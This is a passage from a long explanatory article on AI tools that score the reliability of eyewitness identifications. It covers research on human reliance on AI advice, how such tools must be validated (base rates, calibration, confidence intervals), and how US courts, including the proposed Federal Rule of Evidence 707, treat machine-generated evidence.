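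The study had no LSAT group without AI help, so it can't show whether the students outperformed people working alone. The groups were also small. The paper reports identical test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy, which looks like a copying error, so it is hard to know how reliable the result for corrections is.

Cohen and colleagues say they can't tell why the reasons helped on one task and not the other, because the tasks, the AI models and the quality of the reasons all differed. The reasons may have helped on the LSAT because its questions are already in words, so a student can compare each step of the reasoning with the passage. In a pattern puzzle, the student has to translate a sentence back into shapes. The reasons for the puzzles may also have been worse. They came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers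 had to supply the counts.

The LSAT result is a problem for Fok and Weld's theory, since they had classified written reasons on a similar logic task as impossible to verify. The expert reasons in Cohen's study came from that earlier experiment, and the language model's reasons worked better on the new questions. Whether people can verify an answer may therefore depend on both the task and how well the explanation is written. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can always blame a failure on a poor explanation.

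Even so, in the hard mazes, the trivia questions and the LSAT questions, the explanation pointed to something that settled the answer, such as a wall, a sentence in a source or a step in an argument. A witness's statement contains nothing that settles whether it is accurate. A written reason such as "The witness recalled a specific detail, which suggests a clear memory" sounds like the reasoning on an LSAT question, but people have no passage to check it against. It would probably make them accept the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong.

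### Warnings and delays

When explanations don't reveal an AI's mistakes, telling people how often it makes them can make their decisions worse. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* summarizes an experiment by Kunar, Montana and Watson in which more than 600 people without medical training looked for cancer in breast scans. Most of them used a computer aid that marked suspicious areas and was right 33%, 66% or 83% of the time. The researchers told some participants how accurate their aid was, and those participants were worse at distinguishing scans with cancer from scans without it. They also raised more false alarms with the two less accurate aids.

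Another approach is to let people think before they see the AI's answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 80, 77 and 86 people. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the experiment with 80 people, participants could ask for the AI's answer and did so 27% of the time. When they didn't ask, they made fewer errors on pairs that the AI got wrong and more on pairs that it got right. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the answer always appeared.

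The 77 people in the next experiment always saw the AI's answer and could ask to see its similarity score for the two faces. Those who asked followed the AI less. This made them less accurate when the AI was right and not measurably more accurate when it was wrong. A similarity score alone explains little, so richer explanations might do better.

The 86 people in the last experiment saw the AI's answer from the start in part of the task. In another part, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. The table shows their errors as a share of all decisions.

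| Error | AI's answer visible from the start | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right prediction | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Saw a wrong prediction and accepted it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer | – | 1.92% |
| Total | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. That fits the experiment in which people could ask for the answer, but here the delay reduced both. However, when a person and the AI independently made the same mistake, nothing alerted the person to it. Counting those cases, people ended up sharing the AI's mistakes more often with the delay (2.82% of decisions) than without it (2.12%). Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly with and without the delay.

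Mistakes shared by the officer and the model would be a serious problem with eyewitnesses, because both are likely to rate a mistaken witness as accurate if the witness says "I'm certain, that's him." A system that gives an alert only when their ratings differ would not flag this error.

It still makes sense to record a person's own judgment first, because information on a screen can change what people think they see. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a picture of a criminal with three presumably innocent candidates whom face-recognition software had supposedly found. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the face with the score of 98 as most similar to the criminal's, at 4.21, followed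 by 3.58 for the face with 90 and 3.20 for the face with 84.

The scores did not affect whom people identified. Among those who picked someone, about a third chose the candidate with each score. In the other task, randomly assigned biographical details did affect identifications. Of the people who picked someone, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 23% the man who had served in the Coast Guard, and 26% the man who was in prison at the time and so couldn't have committed the crime.

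This might mean that stories influence people more than numbers do, which would be a reason for caution about written explanations. But the task with scores used white faces and the task with biographies used Black faces, so the difference could have another cause. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores until examiners have recorded a decision, then documenting any change to it. For an eyewitness tool, this record would at least show a court whether the officer doubted the witness before seeing the 75% figure.

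### Keeping the person and the AI apart

Police could go further and never show the AI's answer to the people who judge the witness. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

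The researchers calculated what the procedure would have produced on ten existing datasets, without running a new trial. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Four of the datasets also included people who saw explanations with the advice, under a total of 16 conditions. The procedure was more accurate than these people in 11 conditions, about the same in two and less accurate in three.

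But the procedure was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with the first person, the second person sided against it only 47% of the time. People who saw the AI's advice directly kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, and the second person was more likely to accept its correct answers. When the AI was right and disagreed with the first person, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, while people who saw its advice directly switched to its answer in only 34% of disagreements.

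The procedure needs people who are good at the task without help. All three of its failures came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time. If everyone's mistakes are independent and both people are right a share h of the time, the procedure's accuracy with an AI that is right 80% of the time is

1.6h − 0.6h²

Two people who are each right 80% of the time would raise the accuracy to about 90%. If each were right two thirds of the time, the combined accuracy would only equal the AI's own, and at 51% it would fall to 66%. Real mistakes overlap, so actual results would probably be worse.

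Kelso describes people as only somewhat better than chance at judging eyewitnesses, so they may be more like the people who judged hotel reviews than like the dermatologists. The procedure also takes a lot of work, because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. If an officer and the tool disagree about a witness, looking for camera footage may be a better use of that time than asking another officer to read the same few words.

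## Confirming that a tool is accurate before relying on it

An officer can judge the witness before seeing the tool's estimate of 75%, after seeing it, or without seeing it. Whichever option a department chooses, someone must first test the tool on other identifications to find out whether its estimates are accurate enough to be useful.

### What a validation has to contain

Researchers call such a test a validation. It needs identifications that the developers didn't use to build the tool, and the testers must know whether each one was correct. The test also needs new culprits, not just new witnesses to the videos used in training. Suppose the robber in one staged video had large ears and most people who picked him were right. A model might learn to raise its estimate for the word "ears", which would help with new witnesses to that robbery but not with witnesses to any other. The crime videos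 and mugshots that Fitzgerald and colleagues assembled could supply new culprits.

A test on data from a different experiment is even more convincing. The classifier in *The language of accurate recognition memory* (2019) was trained on the reasons people gave for their answers in a memory task, and it also worked on reasons from two independent experiments that used different procedures. Greenspan and colleagues also tested their confidence classifier on new experiments, but all the witnesses were adults, so the results don't show how well it would work on a child's statement.

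The test should also resemble the tool's daily use. If officers will type in a witness's short answer to "How sure are you?", a test on long statements that volunteers wrote at a computer measures performance on a different task. The delay between crime and lineup, the distance from which witnesses saw the culprit, and the quality of the lineups should also be similar to those in real cases.

The tool must stay the same throughout the test. If the developers look at the results, adjust the model and report how well the adjusted model does on the same cases, those cases have become training data. A cut-off such as "treat scores above 80% as reliable" must also be set before the test, because anyone who picks it after seeing the results is likely to pick one that makes the tool look more accurate than it is.

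Testers have to count both misses and false alarms. Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, compared 237 people with FaceNet, an open-source face-recognition program, on surveillance videos of real crimes. They point out that FaceNet's published accuracy rates of over 99% count only correct responses, not false alarms. An eyewitness tool could score 100% on a measure like that by marking every identification as reliable.

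A tool can also be accurate overall but inaccurate for particular groups. Suppose it gives 1,000 test identifications a score of 80%, and 800 of them are correct, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Of the 1,000 witnesses, 800 saw the robber from nearby, and 85% of them were right. The other 200 saw him from across a car park, and only 60% of them were right. The 80% score is therefore too low for the nearby witnesses and much too high for the distant ones.

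Testing a tool's accuracy for subgroups requires many cases and many different culprits. In the FaceNet study, the program outperformed people regardless of the culprit's race or the video's clarity. But the study used only six videos, one clear and one unclear for each of three races, so the result for each race depends on two faces.

Finally, someone other than the developer should run the test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government body, does this for face recognition. Kleider-Offutt and colleagues report that its tests found more false matches for people of colour than for white people in law-enforcement images, and the most errors with poor images such as border-crossing photographs. No comparable programme is known for tools that read witness statements. The builders of each eyewitness model described here tested it themselves.

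### Why real cases seldom supply the answer

Staged crimes provide ground truth, but not under realistic conditions. The volunteers know that nobody is in danger and that nobody will go to prison because of their choice. They usually look at a lineup within minutes, and unlike real witnesses, they can't decline to view one because they didn't get a good look at the culprit.

In real cases, a conviction doesn't prove that the identification was correct, because the identification may be what persuaded the jury. If we tested a tool against convictions, one that gave high scores to persuasive witnesses would appear accurate, because persuasive witnesses produce convictions. In a case like Uriah Courtney's, this test would have counted a mistaken identification as correct for eight years. Dropped charges don't prove innocence either, since a prosecutor may drop a case because the witness was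 hesitant.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes eyewitness identification as a form of pattern comparison, like other forensic methods, except that one of the two patterns exists only in the witness's memory. This means nobody can repeat the comparison later, as a second examiner could with a disputed fingerprint.

DNA and clear camera footage can settle who committed a crime without relying on the witness, but only in some cases, which may not be typical. DNA exonerations, for example, include no correct identifications, so they can't show how often a tool would cast doubt on a witness who was right. A fairer sample would include every identification that a department collected over a set period, such as two years. Researchers would then look for independent proof in every case, though many cases would still have none.

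Even the FaceNet study, which used footage of real crimes, took its photographs of the culprits from police arrest records. That is reasonable for comparing a program with people, since both are scored against the same answers, but those answers are correct only if the police arrested the right person.

### What filler choices reveal

A witness who picks a filler from a real lineup is certainly wrong, and researchers can use these known errors to estimate the ones they can't detect directly.

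*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, by John Wixted and Laura Mickes, includes field data from 348 lineups that Houston police showed to witnesses of robberies by strangers. Most of the robberies involved a weapon. Witnesses who chose someone rated their choice as "weak tentative", "strong tentative" or "positive". Of the 88 "positive" choices, 71 were of the suspect and 17 of fillers.

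The 17 errors give a rough estimate of how many of the 71 suspects were innocent. In a fair six-person lineup without the culprit, witnesses should pick the innocent suspect about as often as any one of the five fillers. If all 17 filler choices came from such lineups, about 17/5, or 3.4, of the 71 suspects were innocent, and 95% of the identifications were correct. If some of the 17 came from lineups with the culprit, fewer of the 71 suspects were innocent, and the accuracy was higher.

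The researchers used a fuller version of this reasoning, called a signal detection model. It assumes that each face produces a memory signal of some strength. The witness picks the face with the strongest signal if that signal passes a threshold, and reports medium or high confidence if it passes higher thresholds. Signals from culprits' faces follow a bell curve with a higher average than the curve for innocent faces. Software adjusts the curves, the thresholds and the assumed share of lineups that contain the culprit until the model produces about as many suspect choices, filler choices and rejections as the police recorded.

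This model produced the Houston estimate of about 97% for highly confident witnesses. The matching laboratory figure came from 6,230 participants in the experiment by Ayala's team and did not require a model. The agreement is encouraging, but the Houston figure depends on three assumptions.

One assumption is that 50% of lineups include the culprit, a share the researchers chose to make the two figures comparable. When they let the model estimate the share for Houston, the result was 35%, which gives an accuracy of about 95% from the same evidence. The change is small for confident witnesses but can be much larger for others, as the next part of this section shows.

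The estimate of 35% seems hard to trust, because the model was fitted without data on which suspects were guilty. Wixted and Mickes checked the method on laboratory data, where the guilty suspects were known, by fitting the model again without that information. It estimated that 45% of suspects were guilty in a set where the true share was 50%, and 60% in a set where it was 61%.

Another assumption is that the lineups were fair, which some researchers, including Fitzgerald, have questioned. As a check, 48 people who had read only the witness's description tried to pick out the suspect, and they did no better than chance. But that check would not reveal an innocent suspect whom the witness had already seen on social media, or whom police had noticed because he looked like a publicized photo. Wixted and Mickes therefore allowed for such a bias in the model, and its estimates didn't change.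 With 348 witnesses, this evidence is useful but far from conclusive. If witnesses picked innocent suspects three times as often as they picked any one filler, then by the rough calculation above, about 10 of the 71 suspects would be innocent, and accuracy could be as low as 86%.

The remaining assumption is that this was the first test of an uncontaminated memory. Wixted and Mickes stress that their results apply only to such tests and that these conditions may not hold in most real cases.

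The 97% is the accuracy of witnesses who rated themselves highly confident, not of any AI tool. But a department could use filler choices to check a tool in the same way. Suppose it has 300 recorded identifications from fair six-person lineups, 200 of suspects and 100 of fillers, and the tool marks 120 of the suspect choices and 20 of the filler choices as reliable. At most about 20/5, or 4, of the 120 marked suspects would be innocent, an error rate of 3%. If the tool marked the same 120 suspect choices but 60 of the filler choices, the limit would be 12 innocent suspects, or 10%. The department could do this check without knowing who committed the crimes, but it would need recordings of what witnesses said when they picked fillers, which police have less reason to keep.

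### The same tool in three departments

A tool's score also depends on how many of the identifications it sees are correct to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose a tool marks an identification as reliable or unreliable. In testing, it marked 80% of correct identifications as reliable, and 30% of mistaken ones. Three departments each run it on 1,000 identifications:

| Share of all identifications that are correct | Correct ones marked reliable | Mistaken ones marked reliable | Share of marked identifications that are correct |
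|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 640 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 91% |
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 73% |
| 30% | 240 of 300 | 210 of 700 | 53% |

The tool performs identically in all three departments, yet "reliable" means nine chances in ten in one and little better than a coin toss in another. If b is the share of identifications that are correct, then

share of marked identifications that are correct = 0.8b / [0.8b + 0.3(1 − b)]

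The base rate depends largely on how police choose whom to put in a lineup. Wixted and Mickes report laboratory counts that let readers calculate how much it matters. In lineups that showed all the faces at once, participants picked the culprit 64% of the time when he was there, and an innocent suspect an estimated 7% of the time when he wasn't. If half of the lineups contain the culprit, 90% of the suspects whom witnesses pick are guilty. If only one lineup in ten does, because officers include people on a hunch, the figure falls to 51%. For picks made with high confidence, it falls less, from 98% to 84%.

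A tool that gives percentages has the same problem, and developers can correct for it if they know the local base rate. Suppose half of the identifications in the training data were correct and the tool gives the robbery witness 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. In a department where 30% of identifications are correct, the odds before anyone reads the statement are 0.3/0.7 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are

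3 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.29

That is a probability of 56%. The correction assumes that both correct and mistaken witnesses in the department talk like their counterparts in the experiments.

Few departments could make this correction today. Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, explain that the probability of guilt after an identification can be meaningfully estimated only if the share of lineups with a guilty suspect is known. Wixted and Mickes know of only one such estimate for any real jurisdiction, the 35% from Houston. A tool's screen could instead show a range, such as "56% to 75%, depending on how often local identifications are correct", which would be more accurate than a single figure.

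### How many test cases are enough

"90% accurate" may mean that a tool was right in 9 test cases out of 10 or in 900 out of 1,000. A confidence interval shows the difference. (This is a statistician's term and has no connection with the confidence of a witness.) Roughly speaking, a 95% interval is the range of true accuracies that fit the test results reasonably well. A common version, the Wilson interval, is

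[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of test cases the tool got right, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96.

| Test result | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

A perfect record on a short test is weak evidence that a tool is accurate. A tool that was right 10 times out of 10 could still have a true accuracy of 72%.

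The relevant sample size is the number of test cases that resemble the one at hand. If only 20 of the 2,000 identifications in a validation came from witnesses who saw the culprit from far away, the tool's accuracy for distant witnesses has been tested on only 20 cases. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If 1,000 volunteers all watched the same two videos, the test covers only two culprits, and the interval will be too narrow.

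A dispute among psychologists about distant witnesses shows why it matters how many cases an accuracy figure is based on. In an experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, high-confidence identifications were about 97% correct at 3 metres but only 63% correct at 20 metres. The 1,194 participants made only 19 such identifications at 20 metres, and 12 were right. Treated as a simple sample, that gives a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 81%. Wixted and Mickes argue that a few participants who weren't taking the task seriously could have produced the low figure. They may be right, but 19 identifications are too few to show that confident witnesses are reliable at that distance either.

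### What an officer says after the choice

The robbery witness might hesitate, pick a man and say, "I think it's him." The invented model from earlier would score that statement at 55%, since it contains none of the weighted words. If the officer replies, "Good, that's our suspect," and then asks how sure the witness is, the witness might say, "I'm certain," which scores 79%. The officer's remark would have raised the score by 24 points without changing the witness's memory of the robbery.

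Psychologists call this post-identification feedback. According to *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, studies have found robust effects on witnesses' confidence after both correct and false identifications. Suppose that half of all identifications are correct and that, without feedback, 60% of correct witnesses and 10% of mistaken ones say they are certain. Then 86% of the "certain" witnesses are right. If feedback raises those shares to 80% and 40%, only 67% of the "certain" witnesses are right, but a model trained on statements without feedback still gives the word the same weight.

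In his dissertation, Grabman tested classifiers on eyewitness statements collected under good and poor lineup procedures and compared their performance with that of human evaluators. The classifiers distinguished accurate from inaccurate witnesses about as well as people did, or better. But they tended to overestimate the accuracy of witnesses who had received feedback.

This makes a comparison with people a useful part of any validation. In *Detecting recollection* (2024), people who read the reasons others gave for their answers in a memory test judged those answers as well as a machine-learning model did. Their ratings of how much the writers seemed to recall contained more information than they used in their decisions. A department considering a tool should therefore know how well its officers do without one. An officer who was in the room or has watched the recording may also know that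 someone said "Good, that's our suspect", a remark missing from the input of a tool that receives only the witness's answer.

The usual safeguard is a blind lineup, run by an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect and so can't steer the witness towards them. But *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses’ Identification Decisions and Confidence* reports that the reactions of the person running the lineup can still influence both whom witnesses pick and how confident they are. This happened in its main experiment, with 238 people, even though the witnesses knew that this person had no idea who the suspect was. A tool's test results therefore apply only to departments that control how officers behave during a lineup as well as what they know, and a video recording is the best way to check that behaviour.

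### Very sure children in a virtual park

A witness's confidence can also mislead when nobody has said anything to inflate it. In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) used virtual-reality headsets to show a theft in a park to 1,055 people: 485 children aged 5 to 8, 357 aged 9 to 13, and 213 adults. Two men approached a woman on a bench, talked to her and ran off with her bags. The men were in view for either 6 or 34 seconds. Participants then saw a lineup for each thief, one with the thief in it and one without, and rated their confidence on a four-point emoji scale.

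Memory was poor in every group, even though the thieves were in view nearly all the time for the fifth of participants who were checked. When the thief was in the lineup, people picked him 12% to 24% of the time, depending on their age and how long they had seen him. The typical rate in laboratory experiments is about 46%.

The children made 182 choices at the highest level of confidence, and only 22 of these were of the thief. Police would recognize most of the others as mistakes, because they would be choices of fillers. To estimate the rest, the researchers took the 102 very sure choices from lineups without the thief and counted one in six, or 17, as innocent suspects. The accuracy of very sure children was therefore

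22 / (22 + 17) ≈ 56%

The figure was about 70% for the older children alone, but it was based on only six correct identifications. The adults were "very sure" of just eight choices in 426 lineups, and all eight were of innocent people. Eight choices were too few for the researchers to calculate how accurate confident adults were.

Moore and colleagues conclude that high confidence did not signal high accuracy, even though the lineups followed recommended procedure. But the adults seldom claimed to be sure, which fits Wixted and Mickes's argument that people with weak memories usually realize it and seldom express high confidence. The argument doesn't fit the children's results, because they claimed to be very sure far more often and were usually wrong. An earlier study by Winsor and colleagues found that highly confident children were 87% to 97% accurate, but under good viewing conditions.

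The researchers couldn't measure how sharp the video looked to participants, so the headset may have made the faces harder to see than they would be in a real park. They also stopped before collecting as many high-confidence identifications as they had planned. The 56% is therefore a poor estimate for real child witnesses, but it is still a good reason not to apply a figure from adults who watched a clear video to a child who saw a stranger for six seconds.

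A tool that raises its score when a witness says "I'm very sure" relies on the same link between confidence and accuracy that this experiment examined. The experiment didn't include an AI tool, and it used emoji rather than sentences. But if the link is missing, the tool will be wrong most often about the witnesses who sound most confident.

### When language, procedures or software change

A validation may also stop applying when a tool is used with different witnesses or when officers change how they take statements. "Quite sure" is close to "very sure" for many Americans but closer to "fairly sure" for many Britons. If a witness speaks through an interpreter or an officer types a summary, the tool scores words that the witness didn't choose. Once officers know which words score well, they may also, perhaps without meaning to, ask questions that draw those words out, such as "Are you certain?"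 instead of "How sure are you?"

Changes in procedure can alter accuracy as well as wording. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* includes an experiment with fair lineups and with biased ones, in which the fillers were a poor match. People who had seen a face for one second wrongly picked the innocent suspect in 10% of the fair lineups and 23% of the biased ones. They picked the right face about equally often in both. If half of the lineups contained the culprit, 88% of the suspects picked from fair lineups would be guilty, compared with 78% from biased ones. But in a later experiment in the same paper, in which people saw the face for five seconds, the rate of false identifications was 17% for both kinds of lineup.

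Biased lineups also make witnesses more confident in choosing the suspect, whether or not he is guilty, according to a review by Wixted and Wells. Witnesses may therefore sound surer just as their identifications become less accurate, and a tool that reads only their words will raise its score when it should lower it. For the same reason, Palo Alto University's *Making Determinations About the Accuracy of Eyewitnesses’ Identifications of Criminal Suspects* describes confidence statements as informative provided that police collect them using best practices.

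The software can change too. Suppose an update to the invented model adds 0.5 to every total. The robbery witness's score rises from 75% to 83%, and every other witness's score rises too. A test of calibration would reveal this change, but a test of discrimination would not. Developers should therefore number each version, print that number next to every score and repeat the validation when they change the model. They also need fresh test cases from time to time, because a model repeatedly adjusted to do well on the same cases will perform better on them than on new ones.

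Departments can watch for some of these changes themselves, without having to solve any cases. If a tool used to mark 20% of filler choices as reliable and now marks 40%, the tool, the lineups or the way officers ask questions has changed.

### What to have in hand before using a score

Before acting on the 75%, the investigator in the robbery case should have:

- the results of a test by people independent of the developer, on culprits and witnesses that were new to the tool, with ground truth for every identification;
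- the number of test identifications with scores near 75%, how many of them were correct, and the interval around that share;
- separate results for witnesses of about this age, who saw the culprit under similar conditions;
- the base rate in the test, and some idea of how the local one compares;
- the version number of the tool, which should match the version in the test;
- a recording of the lineup that shows whether it was fair, what the officer said, and the witness's first answer in the witness's own words.

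No explanation can replace any of these, but the coloured words may lead the investigator to ask for one. This could happen, for example, if most of the score comes from "certain" and the recording is missing.

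## What the law lets judges and defendants examine

A detective who can't get the items on that list can decline to use the tool, but a defendant usually learns of the tool after the police have used it, and may need a judge's order to see more than its score. In the United States, evidence rules determine which opinions a jury may hear, and discovery rules determine what the prosecution must hand over before trial. Discovery matters even when the jury never hears the score, because the police may have relied on it to build their case.

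### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts. The side that calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added the standard of proof, "more likely than not", to the rule's text. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the rule was amended because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury, as if they affected only the testimony's weight.

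To decide whether a method is reliable, judges start from the questions in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The table matches these questions to the four checks.

| Question under *Daubert* | What the answer helps to check |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Tool accuracy, and cue validity if the tests cover single cues |
| Have other scientists reviewed and published the work? | Cue validity and tool accuracy, indirectly |
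| What is the known or potential error rate? | Tool accuracy |
| Do standards control how people use it? | Whether the tool's test results apply to this lineup |
| Do scientists in the field generally accept it? | Nothing directly |

None of the five mentions faithfulness. The list is not exhaustive, so a judge may still ask about it, but a tool with misleading colours and a good test record could do well on all five. None of them settles whether the man in the photograph is the robber, which the jury must decide.

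The question about error rates is awkward for a tool that gives percentages. If the tool is perfectly calibrated, a quarter of the identifications it scores at 75% are wrong. A judge who hears "25% error rate" might exclude a tool that works exactly as its developers claim. The developers could instead report the error rate for scores above a cut-off, but that rate would depend on the cut-off they chose. A judge would do better to ask how closely the scores matched the truth in similar cases.

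Most criminal trials take place in state courts. Many states follow *Daubert* or a similar standard, but others still use the older *Frye* test, which depends mainly on whether the relevant scientists generally accept a method. Only a few research groups have studied AI tools for eyewitness statements, so a prosecutor would have trouble showing general acceptance.

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which contains the National Academies' eyewitness chapter, gained a chapter on artificial intelligence in its 2025 edition. In that chapter, James Baker and Laurie Hobart explain how machine learning works and how errors and bias get into it, and they suggest questions that judges can ask the parties. Judges don't have to follow the manual's advice.

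### Whether a jury may hear a score for a witness

Even if a tool passes all of these tests, the prosecution would still be asking the jury to hear a machine's assessment of a witness. American courts generally leave it to jurors to decide whom to believe, and most don't let an expert testify that a particular witness is telling the truth.

The closest precedent concerns lie detectors. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman on trial for using drugs wanted to introduce a polygraph test that supported his denial. The Supreme Court upheld a military rule that bans such evidence. Four of the nine justices added that judging credibility is the jury's job and that jurors might defer too readily to a polygraph expert. The other five did not endorse that reasoning. (The military rule also has the number 707, but it has no connection with the proposed federal rule discussed below.)

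A developer could reply that the eyewitness score is about memory, not honesty. Courts treat the two differently. Many courts let psychologists explain how distance, stress or an officer's remarks affect witnesses, and in *State v. Henderson* (2011) the Supreme Court of New Jersey called for jury instructions on such factors. Under Rule 704, an opinion is also not objectionable just because it addresses a question the jury must decide.

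But those psychologists describe witnesses in general. The score estimates whether a particular witness is right, which the National Academies' guide discourages psychologists from doing. In a case that depends on a single identification, a juror who accepts the 75% has nearly accepted a probability of guilt. No court is known to have ruled on a score of this kind, and many judges would probably exclude it. They would be more likely to let a psychologist testify, without scoring the witness, that research has found that witnesses who compare the faces with each other are more often mistaken.

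The defence might want the score too. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the outcome. A score of 40% for the only eyewitness sounds like such evidence. However, in *Wood v. Bartholomew* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled against a defendant whose prosecutors had withheld a witness's polygraph results, partly because the results were inadmissible. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a low score.

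### Rule 707 and the officer who pressed the button

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so if a psychologist relies on the tool and testifies, the judge can examine the tool under that rule. But the officer who typed in the robbery witness's words might tell the jury only that the computer gave 75%. The officer claims no expertise, so Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply. The hearsay rule probably wouldn't help either, because it exists to secure cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Furman gives the example of face-recognition evidence from someone who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works.

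The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Furman chairs, tried to close this gap with a new rule. It decided against changing Rule 702, which it had just amended and which covers every kind of expert. Under the proposed Rule 707, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The rule exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

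According to the National Law Review, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal rules committees, approved publication in June. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) records in the papers for its May meeting that it had received no comments by its November meeting, but by May had received more than 70 in writing and held two hearings.

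Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' group that published *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), feared that the rule would burden evidence courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage, according to the National Law Review. Others objected to the cost, because the richer side has an advantage if a party needs an expensive technical expert to defend or attack a complex system.

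The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers had a different worry. It pointed out in its comments (NACDL, 2026) that the rule assumed parties would offer such evidence without an expert, and that setting conditions for this might encourage it. The Washington Legal Foundation, which usually argues for business interests, similarly warned in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (WLF, 2026) that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. NACDL also noted that states tend to copy the federal rules, so a badly written rule would spread and be hard to correct as technology changed.

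Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Department of Justice argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the new rule dealt with speculative future needs. In testimony for the January hearing, one witness reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer conclusions from generative AI without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

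Both claims could be true. The witness searched for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, while the tools most common in criminal cases recognize faces or analyze DNA. A search of case law is also likely to miss evidence that nobody challenged, and most criminal cases end in guilty pleas, so a machine's output may help convict someone without any judge ruling on it.

### The redraft and the delay

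At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee preferred a longer version limited to artificial intelligence. In outline, Furman gives its terms as follows:

- The party offering the evidence must show that it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.
- This ordinarily takes an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may rely on other proof of reliability.
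- The other side must receive reasonable notice before the evidence comes in.
- The rule does not apply to facts that are beyond reasonable dispute.
- "Artificial intelligence" means a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set.

A draft note to judges says they should consider whether the training data represents the people involved in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. They should also find out what records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have tested it. They should ask whether the other side can get access to the system, for instance through a research licence, and has received enough information about how and why it works.

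That list would be hard to satisfy for the robbery witness. A prosecutor would have to persuade the judge that the staged crimes used in tests are similar enough to a real robbery.

The draft note also says that when nobody can explain a system, judges should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown it to be reliable. But an expert can overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. So a judge could admit an unexplained 75% if the system had good validation. The note describes no similar exception for a tool that has a good explanation but no validation.

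That order of priorities is sensible, for the reasons given in the last section, but it leaves the defence with less to say to the jury. If an expert satisfies the judge before trial, the score could go to the jury without expert testimony, and the note concedes that a machine's output may then be harder to attack than a person's opinion. The defence could bring its own expert or show the jury that the system had given inconsistent results, for example if last year's version of the tool scored the same words at 60%. The note also suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machines make mistakes and that evidence isn't necessarily reliable just because a machine produced it.

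In May, the Advisory Committee agreed that the changes were large enough to require another round of public comment, but it decided to hear from technical experts before asking to publish the redraft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated soon afterwards that no version could take effect for more than three years. The National Law Review says the Standing Committee, which met on 3 and 4 June, sent the rule back for revision, but the Advisory Committee had already decided to hold it back. The judiciary's own report on the June meeting, from U.S. Courts (2026), lists Rule 707 only under "continued consideration".

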